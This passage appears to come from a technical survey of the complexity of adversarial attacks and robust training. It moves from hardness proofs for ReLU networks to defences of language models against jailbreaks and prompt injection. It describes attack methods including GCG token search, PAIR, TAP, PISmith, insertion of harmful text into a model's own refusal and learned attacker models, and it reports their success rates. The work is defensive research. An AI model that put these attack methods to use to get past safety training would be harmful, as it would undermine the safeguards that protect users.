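Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extended this to ordinary attacks, where the question is whether some image within ε of x gets a different class. "NP-complete" means that the problem is NP-hard and that its solutions are easy to check, which here takes one run of the network per proposed image. Proving that no such image exists is coNP-complete. One image is enough to refute the claim, but nobody knows a short proof of safety that works for every network.

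We can show that finding an attack is NP-hard by turning any instance of 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into an attack problem. A 3-SAT instance is a list of m clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether we can set the variables to true or false so that every clause is true. Soltanalian's construction does this with four ReLUs per clause.

Give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Each part of a clause has a value v, equal to the variable's input, or to 1 minus that input after a "not". For each clause the network computes

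$$g = \tfrac{2}{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \max\!\big(0, v_j - \tfrac12\big) \;-\; \max\!\big(0, \tfrac{v_1+v_2+v_3}{3} - \tfrac13\big).$$

Suppose every input is 0 or 1, and k of the clause's three parts are true. The sum contributes k/3, and the last term subtracts (k − 1)/3 if k is at least 1. So a true clause always scores 1/3 and a false one scores 0.

An attacker might hope to do better with inputs between 0 and 1. Let D be the total distance of the three values from their nearest whole numbers. Some algebra turns the score into

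$$g = \min\!\big(\tfrac{v_1+v_2+v_3}{3}, \tfrac13\big) - \tfrac{D}{3}.$$

Suppose we round every input to 0 or 1, with ½ going up to 1. A clause that is true after rounding scores 1/3, and it scored at most 1/3 before. If a clause is false after rounding, each of its values equalled its distance from 0 before rounding, so the average was D/3 and the clause scored at most 0. Rounding therefore never lowers the total. The maximum total is m/3 if some assignment makes every clause true, and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise.

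Suppose a classifier labels an image "dog" when the total is above m/3 − 1/6 and "cat" otherwise. A grey image with every input at ½ has a total of −m/6, so it is labelled "cat". With ε = ½, the attacker can reach any image, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The problem is no easier with a smaller ε, because the first layer can stretch the inputs.

The same proof applies to the reference model. With two classes, deciding whether $Y_0(x)$ is empty means deciding whether an attack on the reference model succeeds. Finding the smallest successful change is at least as hard, because if we knew its size, we could answer the question for every ε.

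Accepting an approximate maximum does not make the problem easy in general. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, because any such approximation would distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, which is already hard.

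The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Without them, the network is a linear map. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that each verification question then becomes a linear program, which standard algorithms solve quickly.

### Robust training and stored lists

Attacking a network means determining whether any input fools it, while robust training means determining whether there are parameters θ for which no input does. A proposed θ is not easy to check, because checking it requires ruling out every attack.

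Questions of this form belong to the class $\Sigma_2^p$. A problem is in this class if an algorithm could quickly check a proposed solution using an oracle that answers any NP question in one step. Most researchers believe that some problems in $\Sigma_2^p$ are harder than any problem in NP.

Marro and Lombardi proved that finding parameters that make a ReLU network robust on even one input is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. They start from the problem of deciding whether, in a formula with two groups of variables, the first group can be set so that no setting of the second makes the formula true. They then build a network that computes the formula, with the first group as parameters and the second as inputs, so finding robust parameters solves that problem.

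This may help explain why attacks so often defeat trained defences. Marro and Lombardi point out that formula problems with this "there is, for all" structure are much harder in practice than plain 3-SAT. They also show that a defence can reverse the attacker's advantage by running when the model is used. Their method, Counter-Attack, tests each incoming input by attacking it. An exact version is NP-hard to run, but fooling it with changes larger than its test radius is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard.

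Training against a finite stored list removes the "for all" from the problem. Suppose the list holds K outputs with their witness inputs, all computed from the frozen reference model. We can check a proposed θ by running the trained model on the K pairs and taking the largest log-odds. If the parameters have fixed precision, deciding whether some θ keeps all K log-odds below a limit is therefore in NP.

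Training can still be hard in theory. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* states that even ordinary training of a ReLU network with real-valued parameters is ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Gradient descent often works well anyway, and with the list it can train the network in the ordinary way, without an attack at every step.

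Building the list still requires a hard search, because we have to attack the reference model to find each witness input. But if the reference model is frozen, we build the list only once.

### Networks with few inputs

Even a network with few inputs can be hard to check, so high-dimensional inputs don't cause all the difficulty. Froese and colleagues give an exact method for networks with few inputs, which lists the regions where the network is linear. Each layer splits the regions left by the layer before, according to which ReLUs are on or off. A linear program then finds the maximum in each final region, and the largest of these is the answer.

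For d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n neurons per layer, this takes about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. Two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons give around 10,000 regions, which is easy. With ten inputs, the bound is $10^{20}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, counting on–off patterns gives a better bound, as in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). A hundred neurons have $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$.

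An algorithm with running time $F(d) \cdot N^c$, where N is the size of the description and c does not depend on d, would make the problem fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in d. Froese and colleagues showed that the problem is W[1]-hard in d even with one hidden layer, so no such algorithm exists unless FPT equals the class W[1], which contains it.

The proof starts from the problem of finding a clique with one node of each colour in a graph whose nodes have k colours. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another. The network has one input per colour, and the value of each input encodes the node chosen for that colour. The codes are chosen so that the sum of any two identifies the pair, which lets the network increase its output for a linked pair based on that sum alone. The maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower if it does not. For k =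 3, the maximum is 6 with the clique and at most 5 without it.

Depth is a separate source of difficulty. If the number of layers can grow, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also concluded that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true, listing the regions is essentially the best possible method. ETH holds that for some c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

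ETH turned out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster algorithm, and Anthropic independently published another in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. The results in the table depend on different assumptions, so the refutation affects only one of them.

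| Result | Assumption behind the claim of hardness | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No fast exact attack on every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Robust training is strictly harder than attacking | NP ≠ $\Sigma_2^p$ | Unaffected |
| No algorithm that is FPT in the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Unaffected |
| Listing the regions is essentially optimal | ETH | Lost its support |

No one has yet proved P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm. The bound in the last row may well be true anyway. Lance Fortnow stresses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a false hypothesis does not make its consequences false.

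The new algorithm gives attackers no practical help. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow notes that the algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general, because rewriting them as 3-SAT can add too many variables. Encoding a network's arithmetic as 3-SAT would probably add many variables too.

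Hypotheses weaker than ETH can give a lower bound that is nearly as strong. Brunner and colleagues propose the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out algorithms that take $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps on formulas of length L, for any fixed ε > 0. (This ε is unrelated to the perturbation radius.) They show that a reduction from 3-SAT carries such a bound over to the new problem. Since the construction above needs only four ReLUs per clause, the hypothesis implies that no exact attack can run in $2^{O(s^{1-\varepsilon})}$ steps on every network with s neurons.

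Restoring the claim about few inputs requires a different assumption. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]*, discusses Szeider's hypothesis about cliques in a k × k grid of nodes. If true, the hypothesis would again rule out finding a clique of size k in $F(k) \cdot n^{o(k)}$ steps. Froese and colleagues' lower bound would then hold again, because the network in their proof has exactly k inputs.

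### Discrete text

Language models also have too many possible responses to search exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, different ten-token responses. Trying them all at a billion per second would take around $10^{30}$ years.

The number of possible inputs alone doesn't explain why text is harder to search than images. If an attacker can shift each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are 17 choices per value and about $10^{3780}$ possible images. But a small change to an image usually causes a small change in the loss, so the gradient is a useful guide. Tokens have no intermediate values, so an attacker can use the gradient to choose a promising swap but has to run the model on the new text to find out whether the swap helped.

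Picking the most likely token at each step doesn't reliably find the most likely response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most likely continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A, so it can't find a response with probability above 0.18, even though the most likely response starting with B has probability 0.36.

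For a single prompt, though, listing the responses that pass the margin can take little computation. Adding a token never raises a response's probability, so the search can drop any opening whose probability is already below $e^\tau$ times the refusal's. For example, a ten-token refusal with an average probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of about 0.107, so with τ = 0, at most nine openings of any given length can survive. The search is no longer small if a jailbreak makes the refusal very unlikely, because many more openings can then survive.

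Searching over prompts allows no such shortcut. We cannot discard an unpromising prompt, because a few more tokens can completely change what the model writes next, as Bhargava and colleagues found. To find $Y_\tau(x)$, we would also need a separate prompt search for every candidate response. This is a good reason to take responses from a dataset, as DAT does, though that limits the set to harmful answers someone has already collected.

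Searching for attacks is in no harder a complexity class for text than for images. Marro and Lombardi's result that deciding whether an attack exists is in NP covers any classifier that runs in polynomial time. It also applies to a language model with greedy decoding and limits on prompt and response length, provided a fast judge decides which responses are harmful, because a proposed jailbreak can then be checked quickly by running the model and the judge.

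### An inner problem with a formula

Not every inner maximisation is hard. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, give the adversary control over only one number. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a preference dataset with an estimate q of the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$. The estimate could come from several annotators' votes. The adversary may replace q with any probability p that satisfies

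$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho,$$

where ρ sets how far p may move. (It is unrelated to the probability threshold used for reachable responses.) Let $\ell_1$ be the DPO loss if people prefer $y_1$ and $\ell_{-1}$ the loss if they prefer $y_2$. The adversary maximises $p\,\ell_1 + (1-p)\,\ell_{-1}$. This is a straight line in p, so the maximum is at an end of the allowed interval:

$$\hat p = \begin{cases} \min\{1,\; q + \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } \ell_1 \ge \ell_{-1}, \\ \max\{0,\; q - \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}\} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

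With q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.04, the square root is 0.1. If the model favours $y_2$, the adversary raises p to 0.6. If $\ell_1$ is 1.31 and $\ell_{-1}$ is 0.31, the average loss rises from 0.81 to 0.91. The increase is the square root times the difference between the two losses, so the method penalises a model for being confident when the annotators are divided.

Since the maximum is exact, Danskin's theorem lets Kim and colleagues insert $\hat p$ into the loss and take an ordinary gradient step, with negligible extra computation. They don't let the adversary change the prompts or responses, because it might then concentrate on text that the model will never see, and the resulting problem is often intractable.

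But DPO-PRO protects against wrong labels, not jailbreaks. When the label is certain, q is 0 or 1, so the square root is 0 and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. In safety training we normally know that refusing a harmful request is the better response, so DPO-PRO adds nothing to ordinary DPO there.

Some inner problems are manageable, falling between a one-line formula and an NP-hard search in difficulty. Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, studied when alternating gradient steps work. They note that finding even a local equilibrium, a point where neither side can gain by making a small change alone, is NP-hard in general, and that one may not exist. They therefore look for points where neither side's gradient gives a direction of improvement.

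Their method finds such points efficiently if the inner function is concave. It also works if the adversary faces no constraints and the inner function h satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. For a maximisation this reads

$$\tfrac12 \|\nabla h\|^2 \ge \mu\,(h_{\max} - h)$$

for some μ > 0. If the gradient is zero, h must be at its maximum, so the search cannot get stuck lower down. DPO-PRO's inner problem is linear and therefore concave. An attack on a ReLU network generally meets neither condition, as the square graph shows.

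### Typical networks

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm finds the exact maximum for every network, but the networks people train may not be among the hard ones. Marro and Lombardi say they chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely training is to produce them.

Their experiments suggest that small trained networks are much easier. They ran seven attacks on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, took the smallest successful change for each image, and compared it with the exact distance to the decision boundary. On average, the attacks overestimated the distance by 2.04% to 4.65%.

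So the combined attacks were nearly exact, though an error of a few per cent can matter for images near the limit. If an image's true distance is 0.098 and the attacks find 0.102, a test at ε = 0.1 will wrongly count it as robust. Exact answers were also available only for small networks, and the error may not stay this low in larger ones.

There would be reason for optimism if small random changes to a hard network made the maximisation easy. The simplex method for linear programs behaves this way. It is slow on some carefully built examples, but adding a little random noise to the numbers makes it fast. Soltanalian tested whether the same is true of ReLU networks by adding noise to every weight and bias. The original values lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005.

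The problem remained hard despite the noise. The proof uses formulas in which either all clauses can be true at once or at least a tenth must be false. The gap between these two cases and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses m, but the effect of the noise is smaller. The chance that noise changes the answer is therefore at most $e^{-m/8}$, or about 0.03% for 64 clauses. An exact method that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would give fast randomised algorithms for all NP problems, which few researchers expect. However, the noise is very small compared with the largest weights, and Soltanalian does not claim that the problem is hard for typical trained networks.

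Since the defender chooses θ, training could also favour networks that are easier to check, but it is hard to know when this has worked. An exact solver can find what an attack missed on a small image classifier, but exact search is infeasible for a large language model.

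## Searching inside the set

When exact search is infeasible, training has to rely on the worst case that a partial search finds. Suppose the search finds a handful of outputs, S, along with their witness inputs. If they all belong to $Y_\tau(x)$, then

$$\max_{y \in S} \ell_\theta(y, x'_y) \;\le\; \max_{y \in Y_\tau(x)} \ell_\theta(y, x'_y),$$

since the largest value in part of a list cannot exceed the largest in the whole list. The search therefore gives a lower bound on the robust loss, just as an attack on the inputs does.

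A search may also pair an output with an adversarial input other than its witness input. The trained model's log-odds can be higher at that input than at the witness input, so the value found may exceed the objective for $Y_\tau(x)$. It is still a lower bound on M, the highest log-odds over all unwanted outputs and all adversarial inputs.

Lower bounds make a model look safer than it is. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the true loss and the loss the attack finds. Training can lower the loss found either by removing failures or by making them harder to find. Suppose two unwanted outputs have log-odds of 1 and 3, and the search finds only the first. If training lowers the first to −2 and leaves the second unchanged, the maximum found falls from 1 to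 −2 while the true maximum stays at 3, so the gap grows from 2 to 5.

Uesato and colleagues showed that such gaps can be large. They attacked published defences for image classifiers with a search that needs no gradients. It shifts all the pixels by a small random pattern, then by the opposite pattern, and uses the difference in loss to choose which way to move. The accuracy of one defence, PixelDefend, on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% under the original attack to less than 10% under the new one. A defence on another dataset fell from 75% to zero. But the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell only slightly from its original 47%, so a search that finds a lower bound can still be good enough to train on.

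### Spreading points over the reachable set

Hamidi and Ye (2024), in *Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks via Learning Confined Adversarial Polytopes*, try to shrink the whole reachable set Z(x). Projected gradient ascent normally follows one image towards a higher loss. Their method, CAP, moves N altered images at once, which they call particles, and pushes the outputs towards the edges of Z(x). For each training image x, it works as follows:

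1. Draw N random perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$, changing each pixel by at most ε.
2. Compute the centre of the N outputs, $C = \frac{1}{N} \sum_n f_\theta(x + \delta_n)$.
3. Move each perturbation a step of size η in the direction that takes its output away from the centre, and project it back into the allowed range:
$$\delta_n \leftarrow \Pi\Big( \delta_n + \eta \, \nabla_{\delta_n} \big\| f_\theta(x + \delta_n) - C \big\|_2^2 \Big).$$
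4. Recompute C and return to step 3, for T rounds in all.

The training step then pulls the final outputs back towards their centre while keeping the clean image correctly classified:

$$\min_\theta \; L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\| f_\theta(x + \delta_n) - C \big\|_2^2.$$

A small reachable set makes a classifier robust. If every point of Z(x) lies within a distance r of the centre C, the difference between two logits anywhere in Z(x) differs from its value at C by at most $\sqrt2\, r$. So if the correct class leads by 3 at C, no wrong class can win anywhere in Z(x) if r is below about 2.1. But the particles are only N members of Z(x), and other members may lie further out, so the particles' largest distance from C is only a lower bound on r.

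The search also selects images by their distance from the centre, not by whether the classifier gets them wrong. Suppose the centre has logits of 3 for cat, the correct class, and 1 for dog. An image with logits 8 and 6 is about 7.1 from the centre but has exactly the same probabilities. An image with logits 1.9 and 2.1 is only 1.6 away, and the classifier gets it wrong. CAP would rank the first image higher. Several particles can also end up in the same region, since nothing in the algorithm keeps them apart.

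Even so, CAP did slightly better than the alternatives. Hamidi and Ye used 10 particles and 40 rounds to train a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, accuracy was 50.24% with CAP, 49.37% with TRADES and 47.63% with ordinary adversarial training. These are averages over five runs with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.1, so CAP's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On the largest network they tried, its lead over TRADES shrank to 0.3 percentage points.

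Ten particles and 40 rounds take 400 gradient computations per image, ten times as many as a single particle needs. Hamidi and Ye conclude that CAP takes the same time to train as TRADES because the particles can move in parallel within a round. That is true only if there is enough spare hardware to run all ten at once, and running them in parallel doesn't reduce the total computation. They do not report how well ordinary adversarial training does with ten starting points, so the gain may come partly from searching more.

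### Wrong answers close to the right one

Searching for the worst prompt is much more expensive, which led Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, to search over responses instead. Their method, LocalAlign, defends against prompt injection. Let u be the user's instruction, d the untrusted data, s the correct response and y a wrong response that the attacker wants. The obvious inner maximisation looks for the data d' that solves

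$$\max_{d'} \; \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid u, d') - \log \pi_\theta(s \mid u, d') \big].$$

The search maximises the trained model's log-odds $\ell_\theta$ over what the attacker can write, for a single fixed y. The usual tool is GCG, a gradient-guided token search. With Gong and colleagues' test settings, GCG runs for 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each step, or 256,000 per attack.

Gong and colleagues estimate that training with this search would take 31,928 GPU-hours. Ordinary fine-tuning took 2.5 hours on two GPUs, or 5 GPU-hours, so training with the search would take about 6,400 times as much GPU time. They describe the gap as more than four orders of magnitude, a factor of over 10,000, possibly because they divided by 2.5 instead of 5, which gives about 12,800. A factor of 6,400 is still enough to rule out the search for most purposes.

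LocalAlign replaces it in three moves. First, Gong and colleagues leave the data as it is and ask which wrong response the model is most likely to give:

$$\max_{y \neq s} \; \log \pi_w(y \mid u, d).$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the model after a warm-up, which consists of training with the existing defence Meta-SecAlign. There are far too many responses to try them all. But s is itself the warmed-up model's greedy response, so it should have a fairly high probability, and perhaps similar responses do too. The second move is therefore to look for the wrong response closest to s:

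$$\min_{y \neq s} \; D_u(y, s),$$

where $D_u$ measures how different two responses are in the context of the user's instruction.

Penalising every response close to s would do harm, though. If a weather forecast changes from sun to rain, the answer to a question about it should change as well. So the third move is to require that y be the model's direct answer to some command c that an attacker could hide in the data. Writing $g_w(c)$ for that answer, the problem becomes

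$$\min_{c} \; D_u\big(g_w(c), s\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_w(c) \neq s.$$

For example, a user asks a true-or-false question about whether a forecast indicates a sunny or cloudy day, and the correct answer is "True". Meta-SecAlign might train on an injected command to multiply a number, whose answer is "98". LocalAlign might instead inject a question about whether the forecast suggests rain, whose answer, "False", is a much easier mistake for the model to make.

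In practice, LocalAlign does not solve this minimisation either, but replaces the token search with one generation step. It gives the model the user's instruction and the data, and asks it to write one short command of the same general type that can be carried out on the same data but needs a meaningfully different answer. The model's direct answer to the command becomes the rejected response y, and the data with the command inserted becomes the adversarial input.

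Nobody checks whether the model would give y when the data contains the command, or whether a reference model prefers y by any margin, so y may lie outside $Y_\tau(x)$. But the attacker could have written the command, so as long as y is truly wrong, the trained model's log-odds for y under that input are still a lower bound on M.

The evidence that closer responses are more likely is weak. Across 6,133 examples, the correlation between a wrong response's distance from the correct one and its log-probability was −0.22. Gong and colleagues expected a negative correlation, but distance accounts for only about 5% of the variation in log-probability. The log-probability is also a sum over tokens, so differences in response length could explain part of the correlation.

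This may be why LocalAlign does not treat all its examples equally. For each example i in a batch, it computes

$$m_i = \log \pi_\theta(s_i \mid x'_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x'_i), \qquad \beta_i = \beta_0 \exp\!\Big( \lambda \tanh \frac{\mu - m_i}{\sigma_m} \Big),$$

where μ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $m_i$ in the batch. The coefficient $\beta_i$ then takes the place of β in the DPO loss. Gong and colleagues call $m_i$ the model's margin, but it is simply $-\ell_\theta$ and has no connection with τ. With their settings, $\beta_0$ = 0.1 and λ = 1, an example one standard deviation below the mean gets a coefficient of about 0.21, and one the same distance above gets 0.047. At the start of training, the first example therefore pulls about 4.6 times as hard. The weighting relies on the trained model's own preferences, which are a more direct guide to danger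 than distance.

The table shows how often simple injections succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B on three tests that differ from the training data. HotpotQA contains questions that take several documents to answer, Qasper contains questions about scientific papers, and InjecAgent tests models that use software tools.

| Training | HotpotQA | Qasper | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.0% | 83.0% | 81.1% |
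| Meta-SecAlign | 44.0% | 45.0% | 13.5% |
| LocalAlign | 8.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| LocalAlign without the warm-up | 17.0% | 14.0% | 0.7% |
| LocalAlign without nearby wrong answers | 24.0% | 27.0% | 21.5% |
| LocalAlign without the weighting | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.2% |

The nearby wrong answers help, but they do not explain the whole improvement on Qasper. The attack success rate there was 38 percentage points lower with LocalAlign than with Meta-SecAlign, and it was still 18 points lower when LocalAlign was trained on Meta-SecAlign's kind of examples. On InjecAgent, all of the improvement depended on the nearby answers.

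The results are also sensitive to how the weighting is done. Without the tanh function, which limits how extreme the coefficients can be, the attack success rate on Qasper was 27%, higher than with no weighting. Dropping any one of the prompt's six requirements raised the rate on Qasper to between 15% and 29%. Even dropping the requirement that the command be short and natural raised it by 8 points.

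Gong and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that imitates the markers separating the user's instruction from the data. On Qasper it succeeded 56% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 9% against LocalAlign. On HotpotQA it still succeeded 23% of the time. They suggest that the injected command is harder to separate from the task when the model must combine several documents.

LocalAlign scored within about two percentage points of Meta-SecAlign, the earlier defence, on tests of general ability. The gap to the undefended model was larger. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% without a defence, 50.2% with Meta-SecAlign and 49.4% with LocalAlign, so most of that gap came from Meta-SecAlign.

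Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their generation step may miss stronger examples, and one of their tests shows that it does. The PISmith attack, which trains a language model to write injections using the defended model's responses as feedback, succeeded against LocalAlign 25.5% of the time on average across HotpotQA and Qasper, compared with 7.5% for the simple injections in the table. PISmith succeeded 65.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, so LocalAlign still made the model much harder to attack.

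Searching only over commands also misses attacks that plant false facts in the data, which anyone who can write there can do. Such attacks succeeded 52.6% of the time against LocalAlign and 60.0% of the time against the undefended model. Gong and colleagues place these attacks outside the problem they set out to solve, but the attacks belong to A(x) if A(x) includes everything the attacker can write.

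### The worst of 32 partial answers

Some attacks insert text into the model's own answer, so that the model continues from words it did not generate. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* searches over the positions in a fixed refusal where a fixed harmful text could be inserted.

The paper argues that ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response. After "I cannot", the original model already finds the rest of a refusal easy to predict. For a token with probability p, the slope of the softmax with respect to that token's logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Training therefore hardly changes the later part of the response, and a harmful passage that begins there can continue. The theory probably explains only part of the effect, because it assumes that later tokens are almost certain, whereas the measured probabilities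 were closer to 0.5.

For each training example, the search draws k = 32 random positions in the refusal. It gives each resulting partial answer w the score

$$\Phi_\theta(w) = \frac{1}{T} \log \pi_\theta(h \mid x, w) \;-\; \max_{r \in R} \, \frac{1}{|r|} \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, w),$$

where h is the next T tokens of the harmful text and R is a list of four short refusals. The score is a log-odds per token. Training then takes the partial answer with the highest score and raises the probability of the original refusal after it.

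This search takes little compute because it generates no new text. It only scores one harmful continuation and four refusals at each of 32 positions, or 160 short passages per example. It finds the exact maximum over those positions, but they are only a sample. If a refusal has 100 possible positions, 32 random draws have only about a 28% chance of including the worst one, though neighbouring positions may be nearly as bad.

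The method also does not solve a true min-max problem, because the search maximises one quantity and training minimises another. Suppose the average log-probability is −1 for the harmful continuation and −3 for the best refusal at one position, and −2 and −3.5 at another. The scores are the differences, 2 and 1.5, so the search picks the first position. But if the original refusal is about as likely as the best short one, the second position has the higher training loss. Danskin's theorem therefore does not apply, even if the maximum is taken over only the 32 positions.

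The search worked well against the attack it imitates. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, insertions of 50 tokens succeeded 80.4% of the time after ordinary safety training, 22.3% after training only on harmful text at the start of the response, and 3.4% with the new method. The benefit did not always carry over to attacks that place harmful text at the start. On Gemma-2-9B, these attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time with the new method and 13.5% with training aimed at the start. Searching every position may leave too little training on the start, which attackers can easily use.

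These success rates are rough, because an attack counted as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so nonsense would count too. In a separate test with other attacks, GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. That comparison was with the original model, so some of the fall may come from the extra safety training rather than from the search. The paper does not report how often the new models refuse harmless requests.

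### An attacker that learns

A fixed recipe for producing attacks does not improve when the defence does. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trains a second language model to search for attacks. Its method, AdvGame, updates this attacker and the defender it attacks in the same training loop. *MAGIC* (2026) instead trains the two models in turn, freezing one while the other learns.

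AdvGame starts from a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless. The attacker writes two new versions of it, and the defender writes two responses to each version. For each version, a judge model chooses the more helpful response if the request is harmless, or the one that better steers the user towards safe information if it is harmful. The defender then trains on the chosen and rejected responses with the DPO loss. The attacker trains with the same kind of loss on its two prompts.

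Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker for getting a helpful answer to a harmful request or an evasive answer to a harmless one. An attacker rewarded for any bad response could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which would teach the defender nothing useful. The judge also rejects prompts that change the meaning of the original request. This design makes the game non-zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is not always the other's loss.

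A KL penalty keeps each model close to its own reference model. As with the adversarial driving generator, a prompt that the reference attacker is unlikely to write needs a higher reward, and gibberish can need a much higher one. Suppose β is 0.1, and under the reference attacker a readable prompt of 20 tokens has an average probability of 0.1 per token, while a gibberish prompt of the same length has 0.0001. The gibberish then needs a reward about 14 higher than the readable prompt's to become equally likely.

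Once the attacker is trained, finding an attack takes a single generation rather than a long search. But the defender trains on the prompts the attacker samples, including the weaker ones. The average loss over those prompts cannot exceed the maximum over A(x), so it is also a lower bound, and usually a looser one than the loss on the worst sampled prompt.

Paulus and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with three attacks that adapt to the model. Two of them, PAIR and TAP, use a language model to write and refine readable prompts. The third was AdvGame's own attacker, which made ten attempts per request. Self-RedTeam is an earlier method in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

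| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

AdvGame helped most against readable prompts, the only kind its attacker searches for. Against GCG, it did no better than Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues deliberately exclude unreadable attacks, arguing that a filter can detect improbable text. The model is still vulnerable to those attacks without a filter.

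The training did little harm to Qwen's general ability. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% in one test, though it rose from 84.4% to 88.0% in another. Jailbreaks from Do Anything Now, a public collection, still succeeded against the Llama model 42.0% of the time, down from 49.3% before training.

Training the attacker lowered the attack success rate, but two other choices lowered it more. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, the rate against Qwen was 8.5% with the full method and 16.6% when the attacker learned only the required format. It was 30.8% when the judge scored each response separately instead of comparing two. The full method generates its training text from a running average of each model's recent parameters, and without this averaging the rate was 49.5%. A good search is therefore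 of limited use if the judge is easy to exploit or the training is unstable.

AdvGame ran on 16 GPUs for at most 48 hours, or up to 768 GPU-hours. This is far more compute than LocalAlign's fine-tuning used, but only about a fortieth of the estimate for token search. The comparison is rough, since the tasks and hardware differ.

A learned attacker can also end up using only a few kinds of attack. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and defender with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt relative to others in the same group. The attacks became less varied during training, and two published remedies did not solve the problem. AdvGame uses a preference loss instead, so its attacks may not narrow in the same way.

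In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this narrowing "attack strategy collapse" and measure it. They sort attacks into a 120-cell grid of 12 types of harm by 10 styles, then divide the entropy of the attacks' distribution over the cells by log 120. The result is 1 if the attacker uses every cell equally and about 0.37 if it uses only six cells equally. The attacker earns a bonus for using neglected cells, which widens the search within the grid but cannot reward strategies outside it.

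The defender may also become vulnerable to an old attack again if the attacker stops using it, because training no longer includes it. Yu and colleagues measure this by replaying earlier successful attacks and recording how much their success rate has risen. To prevent it, they keep successful attacks in a pool and mix some of them into each training batch. They estimate the danger of an attack with *a* successes and *b* failures as (1 + *a*)/(2 + *a* + *b*), gradually giving older evidence less weight. A new attack starts at 0.67 after one success. One refusal lowers that to about 0.5, which keeps the attack in the pool, but a second refusal usually removes it.

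This pool partly serves the purpose of a frozen set, but it also gains new attacks as the defender changes, which requires searching throughout training.

### Choosing a search

The four methods fix different parts of the problem, and most of their blind spots follow from what they fix.

| Method | What stays fixed | What it searches | Cost of the search | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
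| CAP | The image and the radius ε | Perturbations whose outputs lie far from the centre | 400 gradient computations per image | Mistakes close to the centre |
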